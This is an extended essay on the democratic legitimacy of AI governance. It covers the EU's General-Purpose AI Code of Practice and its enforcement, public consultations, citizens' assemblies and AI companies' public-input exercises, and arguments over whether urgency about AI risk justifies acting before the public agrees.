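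A member of the European Parliament later pointed out that the Act requires developers to keep information on the energy used to develop their models, while the Code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the Code was adequate as a whole. The European Ombudsman then opened an inquiry, described in *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. If the Commission is right, only the experts who wrote a bad clause could correct it, and they were not accountable to voters.

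### The Code since August 2026

Twenty-one companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had signed the whole Code by September 2026, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported.

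It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. In one set, it asked developers about safety, security and outside evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data and hadn't joined informal talks with the AI Office. Writers had asked throughout the drafting for more information about what companies trained their models on, so the second set served one of their aims, although the duty to publish a summary comes from the Act.

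Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in some other way. If so, companies that refused to sign still have to measure themselves against the Code. Because it has that much influence over companies that rejected it, the Code needs more justification than the word "voluntary" suggests.

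In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter calling for full enforcement of the Code. The letter's signatories warned that the most demanding obligations still depend on what companies declare about themselves.

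People are also still deciding what the Code means. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), an October report, interprets a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. Companies that signed the Code have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply it consistently, but most of the thousand participants have no seat on it. Civil society has a seat on the Act's Advisory Forum, which can only advise. In November, the Forum elected one co-chair from a digital rights group and another from a company.

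### One useful letter

The best defence of consultation is that a comment can improve a rule even if the commenter represents nobody. Suppose the senator in the imagined case publishes the researcher's draft before introducing it. A hospital writes that her definition of a "safety incident" would make it file a report whenever its appointment software crashed. He needs only one such letter to see that the definition is wrong. Nina George of the European Writers' Council made a similar practical point about the Code when she said that authors can't check whether a company respected their refusal unless it lists the works it used.

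Consultations also create a record. Corporate Europe Observatory could compare drafts because the AI Office had published them, whereas nobody outside the senator's office could have done this with the researcher's private draft. Officials who know others will compare drafts have a reason to avoid changes they can't explain.

Consultation comments are a poor guide to what people want. Suppose 7,000 people in a town favour a strict AI rule and 3,000 favour a lenient one. If 1 in 1,000 of those who favour the strict rule write in, and 1 in 100 of those who favour the lenient one, the council will receive 7 letters for the strict rule and 30 for the lenient one. Officials who counted the letters would think 81 per cent of the town wanted the lenient rule, when 70 per cent wanted the strict one. The political scientists Jason and Susan Webb Yackee found in 2006 that American agencies tended to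 change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted. Some of those comments may have been better informed, but that is no reason to treat them as the public's view.

Critics say that consultations make decisions look as if the public had agreed to them. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American planner Sherry Arnstein classed consultation as tokenism when nothing guaranteed that officials would take people's views into account. Alrawi calls the EU's work on AI "post-democratic", meaning that democratic forms survive while unelected people hold the real power.

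The Code gives this charge some support. When it was published, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs." Many of those stakeholders had protested about it that spring. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that staying in the process would let officials use the group's presence to "rubber stamp" the result, while leaving might make the rules weaker. Reporters Without Borders left, but most groups stayed, and it would be wrong to treat their staying as consent.

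The charge fits the American Action Plan's goal, which wasn't open to comment, and perhaps Colombia's roadmap. But it fits the Code less well, because the drafters changed the text a good deal, even if they listened to some participants more than others.

A consultation mostly adds throughput legitimacy, because people can object while the text can still change, and officials can explain why they disagree. It adds little input legitimacy, because respondents choose themselves and nobody authorised them to speak for others. The Code's input legitimacy comes almost entirely from the AI Act, which elected bodies passed. That is why Ebers, who thought the Code demanded too much, and the protesting legislators, who thought it demanded too little, both compared it with the Act.

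Officials could improve the process fairly cheaply. They could publish every comment, answer the main objections one by one, and send each draft to civil society on the day they send it to companies. Better publicity would bring in more comments, but still only from people with the time and desire to write. To learn what everyone else would think after hearing the arguments, a government has to ask them, for example by bringing together citizens chosen by lot.

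## Can randomly selected citizens decide questions about AI?

Political scientists use the term mini-public for a group of citizens chosen by lottery to be representative, who hear evidence, deliberate and report their conclusions. The best-known form is the citizens' assembly. Its supporters say it can show a government what people would think if they had time to study a question. Many also make the stronger claim that the group's conclusions should carry some authority with everyone else.

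### Reasons that others could accept

Both claims draw on deliberative democracy, a family of theories in which laws get their legitimacy more from public reasoning than from counting votes. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. The American philosopher Joshua Cohen had proposed a similar test in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), under which a decision is legitimate if and only if people reasoning as equals could freely agree to it.

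Cohen called a discussion "free" if no authority or threat settles the matter in advance. It is reasoned if people have to give reasons for their proposals and only those reasons decide the outcome. The participants are equals if anyone can raise an issue and nobody's wealth or rank counts. Cohen thought they should aim for consensus but expected that they would often have to vote.

The test rules out some arguments that work well in ordinary politics. Suppose Anna and Tom are discussing the AI system that designs medicines but might cause a disaster. If the system's owner tells them it will make him rich, he gives Tom no reason to accept the danger. If he says it will save 3,000 patients a year, he gives Tom a reason, though Tom may still think it isn't good enough.

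No country can hold such a discussion among millions of people. Habermas and Cohen only asked what people *could* agree to, which leaves open how anyone would find out. A mini-public is an attempt to find out by holding the discussion on a small scale.

### From a lottery to a recommendation

Suppose that the senator in the imagined case wants residents to advise him on how much AI risk the state should accept. A typical assembly would go like this:

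1. **Lottery.** Organisers write to 20,000 randomly chosen households, and 800 people volunteer. A second draw picks 100 of them, so that the group resembles the state in age, sex, education and region. The organisers pay members for their time.
2. **Briefing.** Members receive written material that explains the subject and the main positions. An advisory group that includes opponents checks it for balance.
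3. **Questioning.** Experts and campaigners give short talks, and members question them. Good assemblies let members ask for further witnesses.
4. **Discussion.** Members talk at small tables with a trained facilitator, who keeps confident people from taking over.
5. **Recommendation.** Members draft proposals, vote on them and publish the results with their reasons. The senator replies.

The process usually takes several weekends. A deliberative poll, which James Fishkin of Stanford University developed, is shorter and involves no drafting. Participants answer the same questionnaire privately before and after the discussion, and the change in their answers is the main result.

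Claudia Chwalisz, who runs the organisation DemNext, argues in Denizen's *Citizens Assemblies* that a lottery also changes people's incentives. Members can't stand for re-election, so they have no campaign to pay for and lobbyists have less to offer them. This is an advantage over a legislature, but voters can't remove members who do the job badly.

Selection isn't fully random, because people choose whether to volunteer. In the example, only 4 per cent of the households produced a volunteer, and people who give up several weekends to discuss AI are probably more interested in politics than their neighbours. Quotas for age and education don't correct for that. Chance can also skew the vote. If everyone in the state heard the same evidence and split evenly, an assembly of 100 would give 55 or more votes to a particular side about 18 per cent of the time. A narrow vote in an assembly is therefore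 weak evidence of what an informed public would choose.

### Cambridge, 1976

Critics of mini-publics often doubt that ordinary people can handle a technical subject. Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this half a century ago on a danger that resembled AI in some ways, since scientists had warned about their own research.

In 1974 a group of prominent biologists asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. About 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most experiments could resume if laboratories matched precautions to the estimated hazard, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering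 human genes off the agenda. The National Institutes of Health turned the scientists' conclusions into guidelines for federally funded research in June 1976.

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments in the second-highest risk category. Some of its biologists objected, and the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, held noisy public hearings. The city council asked for a three-month moratorium, later extended, and the city manager appointed a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise on whether the research threatened public health. None of its eight members was a molecular biologist; they included a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer, a doctor, a former city councillor and a businessman who sold heating oil.

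The board spent more than 100 hours on the question over about four months. Members heard and questioned scientists from both sides. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with extra safeguards such as a city committee to oversee it and further tests on the organisms. The council turned most of these recommendations into law the next month, and applied the law to privately funded research, which the federal guidelines didn't cover.

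The board wrote in its report that decisions about dangerous research "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment". Yet its verdict was close to what the scientists at Asilomar had wanted. It did not ban the experiments, but it also did not approve everything Harvard asked for.

Later research suggested that the experiments were much safer than many had feared, so the board's decision to permit them looks wise. But it might have looked just as reasonable at the time if the danger had been real. The case does show that lay people could understand a dispute between experts well enough to improve the rules. It isn't evidence about lotteries, because the city manager picked the members. The board also had a narrow question about a few laboratories in one city, whereas an assembly on frontier AI would have to judge systems that might change before it had finished.

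### Stroke patients and scam advertisements

Public bodies have since put questions about AI to mini-publics. In 2019 Sabine van der Veer and colleagues ran two citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester, each with 18 members who met for five days. They asked the jurors whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions, when it couldn't do both. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, jurors preferred accuracy. For choosing job applicants and deciding which offenders could avoid court, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy.

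The jury was well suited to decide whether an AI system should give up some accuracy to explain its decisions. Engineers can measure how much accuracy is lost, but they have no special knowledge of whether a rejected applicant deserves an explanation. The jurors also gave different answers for different uses, which is hard to learn from a poll that asks people whether they want "explainable AI".

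Taiwan's government held a larger exercise in 2024, when deepfakes of well-known people were promoting investment scams online. Audrey Tang, then the minister of digital affairs, had introduced online "alignment assemblies" in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, according to TIME's *Audrey Tang*. The ministry texted 200,000 random numbers to ask how to solve the problem together, and thousands of people volunteered. The ministry chose 447 of them to match the population, according to Tang. They met online in rooms of about ten, where each person had to persuade the others before an idea could go further.

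Language models helped to combine the ideas, a task that Tang says would usually take human facilitators a week. Tang reports that 85 per cent of the assembly agreed to the final package and that the rest said they could live with it. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify who pays for advertisements.

Tang also says that advertisements impersonating people fell by 94 per cent within a year. This is the organiser's own figure. Even if it is right, it is evidence that the law worked but not that the law needed an assembly, because officials could have thought of verifying advertisers without one. The assembly's main contribution may have been political. Taiwan is wary of censorship, and a minister proposing new duties for platforms could point out that a cross-section of citizens wanted them.

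### When AI companies ask the public

AI companies have also run such exercises. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles that Anthropic uses in training its models. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* warns that without such work, "private defaults become global rules". Participants used the website Polis to propose principles and vote on each other's, submitting more than 1,100 statements and casting about 38,000 votes.

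In the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, about half of the public's principles matched Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people. Anthropic trained a small model on each version and found them about equally capable, but the public's model showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes. These results are encouraging about the quality of public input, but the experiment wasn't really a mini-public, because participants couldn't question experts or discuss anything with one another. The organisers had also screened out people who knew nothing about AI.

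In May 2023 OpenAI announced its "Democratic inputs to AI" programme, which gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways of asking the public how AI should behave. That year Wojciech Zaremba, one of the company's founders, asked Tang how far public deliberation could settle decisions about AI policy, in a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. OpenAI then set up a small team to continue the programme's work. In August 2025 it reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people in various countries about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI said respondents mostly agreed with the document, and it made some changes where they didn't.

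In August 2026, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University who had advised the programme, wrote in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the programme never came close to what OpenAI could have done with its reach. The company had 900 million weekly users by then, and nearly 1,000 teams had applied for the ten grants.

Meta came closest to a proper deliberative process. In 2022, it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to bring nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. The next year, a forum on AI chatbots had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After reading balanced material and questioning experts, majorities in each country accepted chatbots that seem human or that remember past conversations, as long as users know. Meta held another forum on AI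 in 2024.

These findings about chatbots are useful, but Meta chose the subject. It didn't ask whether it should release its most powerful models for anyone to download, a decision with much larger consequences for people who never use them.

### Six levels of power

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a way to measure how much such exercises change. Their Democracy Levels framework, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, describes how much power a "unilateral authority", such as a company or regulator, has passed to a democratic process:

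- **Level 0:** the authority decides alone.
- **Level 1:** the process informs the authority, which chooses the question and interprets the answer.
- **Level 2:** the process produces a finished decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a method fixed in advance.
- **Level 3:** the decision is binding, as long as it is feasible and within the agreed subject.
- **Level 4:** binding processes start automatically when some condition occurs, for example before the release of a new model.
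- **Level 5:** democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place.

Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, put Meta's forums at Level 1. They say Collective Constitutional AI was arguably a move from Level 0 to Level 1, since Anthropic edited the principles and used just one of them to train a model it released to customers. If Anthropic had set its criteria for accepting or rejecting the public's principles beforehand, the exercise could have reached Level 2. OpenAI's grants paid for prototypes and so transferred no power, while its 2025 survey fits Level 1.

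Landemore points out that Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026 that a small internal team had written with advice from some outside experts and the model itself. Level 1 doesn't oblige a company to ask the public again. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (2025) draws a similar warning from studies of online participation in the United States and Singapore, where people took part readily but had little influence unless an institution had committed to act.

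By the same standard, Taiwan's assembly and the Cambridge board were also at Level 1, since elected politicians could have ignored both. Their recommendations mattered more than those of Meta's forums because the politicians made laws and had to answer to voters. The framework measures how much power an authority gives away, so it is little help in judging whether the authority should have had that power.

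A higher level isn't always better either. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding an organisation to a process with uninformed or unrepresentative participants could lock in a bad decision. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which they place at Level 4, but Meta didn't design it to represent anyone. They think the case for giving up power is strongest when a decision seriously affects third parties who can't easily avoid the effects, such as the decision about how safe a model must be before release. None of the companies' exercises gave the public a binding say over that.

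### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026 Landemore and Tang proposed a citizens' assembly on that kind of question. It would represent the diversity of humanity, stay independent of AI companies and national governments, and help set the pace of frontier AI. Their argument begins with a race between AI companies inside a larger race between the American and Chinese governments. Competitors in both races fear being overtaken if they slow down. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding regulation at home.

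Landemore and Tang think such a race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them could catch a hare alone, but a hare is a poor meal, so a hunter goes after one only if he doubts that the others will stay. Many people treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

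Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 4 to each country, racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a government puts the chance that its rival will slow down at *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* to it on average, so it should slow down only if *p* is above 75 per cent. If it starts at 50 per cent and somebody gives it good reason to raise this to 90 per cent, it will change its policy without anyone forcing it to.

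Landemore and Tang say this assurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI had just promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. But evaluators who are brought in by a company and apply its definition of danger can't reassure its rivals, let alone a foreign government. A global assembly would be a witness that belongs to neither side.

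This assumes that governments prefer a joint slowdown to a lead. Suppose instead that a government expects lasting military superiority from being the only one to race, and so values that outcome at 5, while the other numbers stay the same. Racing then gives it 5 instead of 4 if its rival slows down, and 3 instead of 0 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and more trust doesn't solve it, because a government that is sure its rival will slow down gets its best outcome by racing. President Trump's threat to take action against companies that slowed down suggests that his administration valued a lead highly, though it may also have doubted that China would slow down.

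Governments would also have to find the assembly credible. If a lottery gave out 1,000 seats by population, about 170 members would come from China and about 40 from the United States. An American president might refuse to take advice from such a body, and Chinese members might not feel free to contradict their government. Members would have to rely on evaluators to find out whether a laboratory was secretly training a larger model, so the assembly is better suited to judging what level of danger would justify slowing down than to catching anyone who breaks the agreement.

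Landemore had set out a broader three-stage plan the month before. First, chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do and never do, which could produce a draft within months. Smaller groups would then discuss the draft online with AI facilitators. Finally, national and local assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the earlier text. She compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring.

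She sees the risks of letting companies run the first stage. She cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 AI models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models often held more extreme values than the average respondent. A company-run first stage also fits poorly with the independence from AI companies that she and Tang asked for in September. She answers that later stages would correct the first, much as democracies built on early constitutions that only men had written. This would work only if governments supplied official standing, public money and a commitment to act on the results, which she says companies can't provide.

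Governments haven't always kept their promises to citizens' assemblies. Landemore cites France's Citizens' Convention on Climate as proof that such assemblies work. President Macron promised its 150 members that he would pass on their proposals "without filter", but he immediately rejected three of the 149, and the government later weakened many others.

Landemore (2023), writing with Tang and Andrew Sorota, argued for a global assembly on AI before Anthropic and OpenAI made their promises. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) listed several designs, including local discussions that follow a common plan and a body that would pay existing assemblies to take on AI questions. In March 2025, Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were setting up a global assembly, but with climate change as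 its first subject. By summer 2026, a campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI was asking for citizens' deliberation to become part of the United Nations' dialogue on AI governance.

### Cristina Lafont's objection

Suppose that governments did agree to follow a global assembly. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, would say that everyone outside it still had no good reason to obey. She is a deliberative democrat herself, and in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) she argued that giving mini-publics the power to decide betrays the theory that inspired them. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

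1. People govern themselves only if they can see the laws they must obey as ones they have reason to accept.
2. A mini-public's members may come to accept a law because of evidence and arguments that they heard together.
3. Other citizens didn't hear these arguments, or weren't convinced by them.
4. If they must obey anyway, they are deferring to the members' judgement without being able to check or control it.

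Lafont calls this blind deference, which is also what people do when they simply let experts decide. Epistocrats and supporters of binding mini-publics both ask citizens to obey a few people because those people are better informed, whether as rulers who know more or as mini-public members who have learned more. The other citizens get the resulting decisions without the reasons behind them. This is the shortcut her title refers to. She thinks the only democratic route is the long one, in which citizens try to change one another's minds.

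The natural reply is that assembly members, unlike experts, are ordinary citizens, so the rest of the public can trust them to reach the conclusion it would have reached itself. Lafont answers that members resemble the public only when they arrive, because the assembly is meant to change their opinions, and after weeks of learning about AI they no longer think as the public does.

Suppose an assembly of 100 starts with 60 members against an AI system that designs medicines and 40 for it, and ends with 30 against and 70 for. If none of the original supporters changed sides, half of the 60 opponents did. Tom, who is outside the assembly and opposes the system, can't tell which half he would have been in. The vote gives him some reason to reconsider, but no reason to believe he would have changed his mind.

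Lafont would keep mini-publics but have them address other citizens instead of deciding for them. An assembly could show that an existing policy conflicts with considered opinion, or warn people about a subject they haven't thought about yet. Computing thresholds and outside audits are good examples of such subjects. An assembly could publish its reasons and leave the public and its representatives to debate them.

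The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers on AI and democracy have concentrated too much on sortition, the selection of citizens by lot, and should study the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Unlike a union or a party, a citizens' assembly disbands after a while, so it is no longer there to respond if a government ignores its recommendation.

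### Landemore's reply

In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore argued that a large society has to let some people decide for others, so the question is how to choose them. Elections favour people who are rich, confident or well connected, whereas a lottery gives everyone the same chance of holding power. She also wants assemblies to be open, so that outsiders can follow the debates, send in proposals and force a referendum on the result. On this view, Tom doesn't defer blindly, because he can read the assembly's reasons and campaign to overturn its decision.

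Lafont's standard seems too strict if it condemns all delegation, since very few people have read the laws their parliament passed last year. But voters can at least choose a party whose general outlook they share, and remove it later. A lottery doesn't let them do either. In a global assembly of 1,000 people, each of the world's eight billion inhabitants would have an equal chance of a seat, but at about 1 in 8 million, that chance would hardly give anyone a say.

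The right to a referendum is a better answer. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had 99 ordinary members when it discussed abortion in 2016 and 2017, and 64 per cent of those voting favoured allowing it without restriction as to reasons. In a 2018 referendum, 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. Voters did not have to defer to the assembly, though many probably learned something from it.

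Voters don't always agree with an assembly. Another Irish assembly recommended changes to the constitution's wording on the family and on care. The government put its own versions to a referendum in 2024, and more than two thirds of voters rejected each of them. The government's wording differed from the assembly's, so the vote wasn't a direct test of the assembly's proposals, but it is a reason not to assume that the whole electorate would decide as an assembly does.

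### Who writes the briefing?

Even people who accept Landemore's reply may worry about how the assembly is briefed. Members of an assembly on AI will know little about the subject at the start, so whoever prepares their material and chooses their witnesses could steer them towards a particular answer. For example, an AI safety researcher who failed to persuade legislators might persuade the assembly by writing its information pack.

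Whoever writes an assembly's briefing pack could influence its members without including anything false. The pack could give the risk of disaster from an AI system used in medicine as 1 in 1,000 a year or as about 3 per cent over 30 years. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds more alarming. The choice of question matters as much. An assembly asked "How fast should frontier AI advance?" is likely to talk about catastrophe, while one asked "What should AI do for this state?" is likely to talk about schools and jobs.

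*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, June 2026) makes a proposal with this weakness. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would choose three constitutions for AI models, and companies would have to train a model on one of them to sell it to the federal government. This would give the council much more power than any of the companies' exercises gave their participants, probably Level 3 for government purchases. But the members would first spend three months on training materials that AI experts in government and industry had compiled and a federal agency had vetted. Critics of the industry would have no guaranteed part in writing these materials. The council would also choose among constitutions that others had drafted, most likely AI companies and research organisations, though a public petition with 100,000 signatures could add one.

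Assemblies do better on some questions than others. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that assemblies could set limits on what officials may do and later judge whether officials kept to them. Members can draw on their own sense of what is acceptable when answering such questions. They would depend far more on their briefing if asked how likely a model is to escape human control.

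Organisers can also make a briefing harder to bias by requiring people from opposing sides to approve the same text, publishing it before the assembly meets, and letting members call witnesses the organisers had not planned to invite. The Cambridge board had an advantage because Harvard's own scientists disagreed in public and both sides wanted to be heard. The obvious opponents on AI are also easy to find, but an advisory group with one worried researcher and one optimistic investor would leave out people mainly concerned about discrimination or surveillance.

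A more demanding check is to hold two assemblies on the same question and have a different rival group brief each one. If both reach similar conclusions, the briefing probably didn't decide the matter. If they differ, the difference could still be due to chance, since two assemblies of 100 could easily end up 10 percentage points apart even with identical material. If the senator doesn't want to pay for two assemblies, he could at least have the researcher give her evidence in the same session as an expert who thinks her tests are useless, and let the members question both.

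## Can urgency justify acting before the public has agreed?

Assemblies, elections and ordinary laws all take time. The Cambridge board needed about four months to reach a view on a few laboratories. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree.

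Someone alarmed by this difference in speed might reason as follows:

1. Advanced AI may soon cause harm that is severe and impossible to undo.
2. The harm could arrive before the public has agreed on a response.
3. So people who see the danger may act before the public has agreed.

Anyone may publish a warning or stop their own project, whether or not there is an emergency. Urgency therefore matters to the argument only if acting means binding other people, as the researcher in the imagined case did when she slipped a clause into the bill the night before the vote.

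Prominent people in AI policy rarely defend acting before the public has agreed. Senator Bernie Sanders called AI "a national emergency" in December 2026, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, but he was asking Congress to act. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *TIME* that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. Even he wanted governments to agree on the ban and enforce it. Still, people who think there are only a few years left may see less point in publishing a draft early or hearing from opponents.

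### Is there really no time?

The first premise doesn't require certainty. A 5 per cent chance of catastrophe would be a good reason to hurry, and many researchers put the chance at least that high. It is harder to establish that the danger is coming soon, which matters because a danger 20 years away would leave plenty of time to consult people.

Legislatures are more capable in an emergency than the second premise implies. In September 2008, as banks were failing, the US Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, sent Congress a three-page plan to spend up to $700 billion on troubled assets. It would have barred courts from reviewing his decisions. The House voted down a revised bill, and Congress then passed a much longer one with more oversight, 13 days after Paulson sent his plan. The emergency shortened the debate, but legislators could still refuse the plan and change it.

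Congress could see banks failing, though, and it seldom acts so fast on a forecast. An AI catastrophe might come without such a warning. But advocates also have to distinguish slowness from disagreement. If members of Congress haven't yet considered a bill, urgency is a reason to press them. If most of them have considered a pause and think the risk is worth taking, they have made a decision, and advocates who call it delay actually disagree with it.

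### Safety before democracy

The fullest philosophical case for putting safety first is about climate change. Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, distinguishes two levels of legitimacy. A government has foundational legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe, now and in the future. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses power in ways they can accept, which in most countries today means respecting democracy and individual rights. Usually a government can do both. When an emergency makes that impossible, Mittiga thinks safety takes priority, because people can't enjoy democracy or rights for long in a society that is collapsing. He cites COVID-19 limits on movement and meetings as an example, and presents his conclusion as a warning about what happens when governments let crises grow.

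He also suggests three conditions for authoritarian measures. They should be necessary, meaning that nothing else would work quickly enough or on a large enough scale, they should have a reasonable chance of success, and they should go no further than the crisis requires. The midnight clause doesn't meet the first condition, since the researcher could have phoned the senator. It may not meet the second, because nobody knows how well her safety tests work.

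More basically, Mittiga is writing about what governments may do. A government that suspends an election is at least responsible for keeping people safe. A private researcher has no such official role, so Mittiga's argument wouldn't give her emergency powers even if AI were as dangerous as she believes.

A reply to Mittiga on ZNetwork argues that Western countries have failed on climate change because they have too little democracy, not too much. That is hard to prove, and Mittiga can point to voters who rejected carbon taxes. But the argument fits American AI policy fairly well. Large majorities tell pollsters they want safety standards, while Congress, which companies lobby heavily, hasn't passed any. Advocates who bypassed the public to get such standards would be bypassing people who mostly agree with them.

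### Who declares the emergency?

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, wrote in 1922 that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. His definition shows why emergency powers are dangerous, since the person who declares an emergency often gains power from it. Under America's National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can declare an emergency and renew it every year. President Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran was still in force more than four decades later. In 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution.

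People who warn about AI can also gain from being believed. Quartz described an earlier essay by Amodei as partly a "positioning statement" for his company, and safety institutes find it easier to raise money when donors are frightened. The warnings may still be true, but someone with less to gain should confirm that there is an emergency.

People who want faster AI development can make the same argument. In January 2025 Trump declared a national energy emergency, partly because, he said, the United States needed reliable energy to stay at the forefront of technological innovation. Supporters of racing China say that a few years' delay could give China a permanent lead. If urgency entitles safety advocates to act without public agreement, it also entitles their opponents to, and the side with better access to the president will win.

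### One chance in a million

Suppose an advocate claims, without evidence, that a law would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to 8,000 expected lives saved. At $10 million a life, the law would be worth $80 billion, and nobody could show that her figure was wrong. But a critic could claim, also without evidence, that enforcing the law abroad would add a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear war that killed everyone, which would cancel out the benefit.

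The philosopher Neil Manson objected in 2002 to some versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. He argued that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an action, it also forbids the precaution, which might cause a catastrophe too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle are paralysing, because every option carries risks.

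Possible catastrophes can also seem to justify very intrusive measures. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what governments might need to do if a future technology let almost anyone destroy civilisation. He imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that officials would monitor. He wasn't recommending this, but someone sure enough that such a technology was coming might.

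The AI safety community can fairly reply that it puts the risk well above one in a million. That answers the objection to worrying about AI at all, but a particular law might still reduce the risk by only a tiny and unknown amount.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule, that people should focus on avoiding the worst outcome when they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about the gains they would give up, and face a realistic outcome they couldn't accept. Tom, who would have banned the AI system that designs medicines, might think superintelligence meets all three conditions. Anna would deny that the gains matter little, since in her view they are thousands of lives saved.

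### Does a pause keep the choice open?

Advocates of a pause, including supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence, say that people can end a pause but might not be able to regain control of a superintelligence. Companies already make smaller irreversible decisions. For example, a company that lets anyone download a model can't recall the copies.

There is also a practical reason to act early. David Collingridge pointed out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what it will do. By the time its harms are clear, companies and customers depend on it.

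Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that waiting is costly as well. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone now alive will die of something, and a superintelligence might cure ageing. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well and kept everyone as healthy as a young adult. If *p* is the chance that it kills everyone instead, building it raises life expectancy as long as

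(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *p* below about 97 per cent. Bostrom's simplest model gives roughly this result.

Bostrom doesn't claim that a 97 per cent risk would be acceptable. His other models allow for the progress that safety research could make during a delay, and for the possibility that a person's thousandth year is worth less to her than her fiftieth. In many of them, the best course is to move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before using it fully. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also leaves out the interests of people who don't yet exist, which were central to Bostrom's earlier warnings about AI. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the paper mostly supports rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

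The case for a one-year pause in AI development depends on how much safer a year's work would make AI and how soon AI would save lives, and nobody knows either figure with any confidence. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, the pause would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation among eight billion people. If superintelligence would have prevented only a tenth of those deaths, a reduction of 0.075 points would be enough.

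Averages also hide conflicts between people's interests. A dying woman of 85 has little to lose if AI is built quickly and perhaps a great deal to gain, while a healthy child has perhaps 70 years of life to lose. Neither has agreed to the risk of building it or the harm of waiting, and a pause keeps the choice open only for people who live until it ends.

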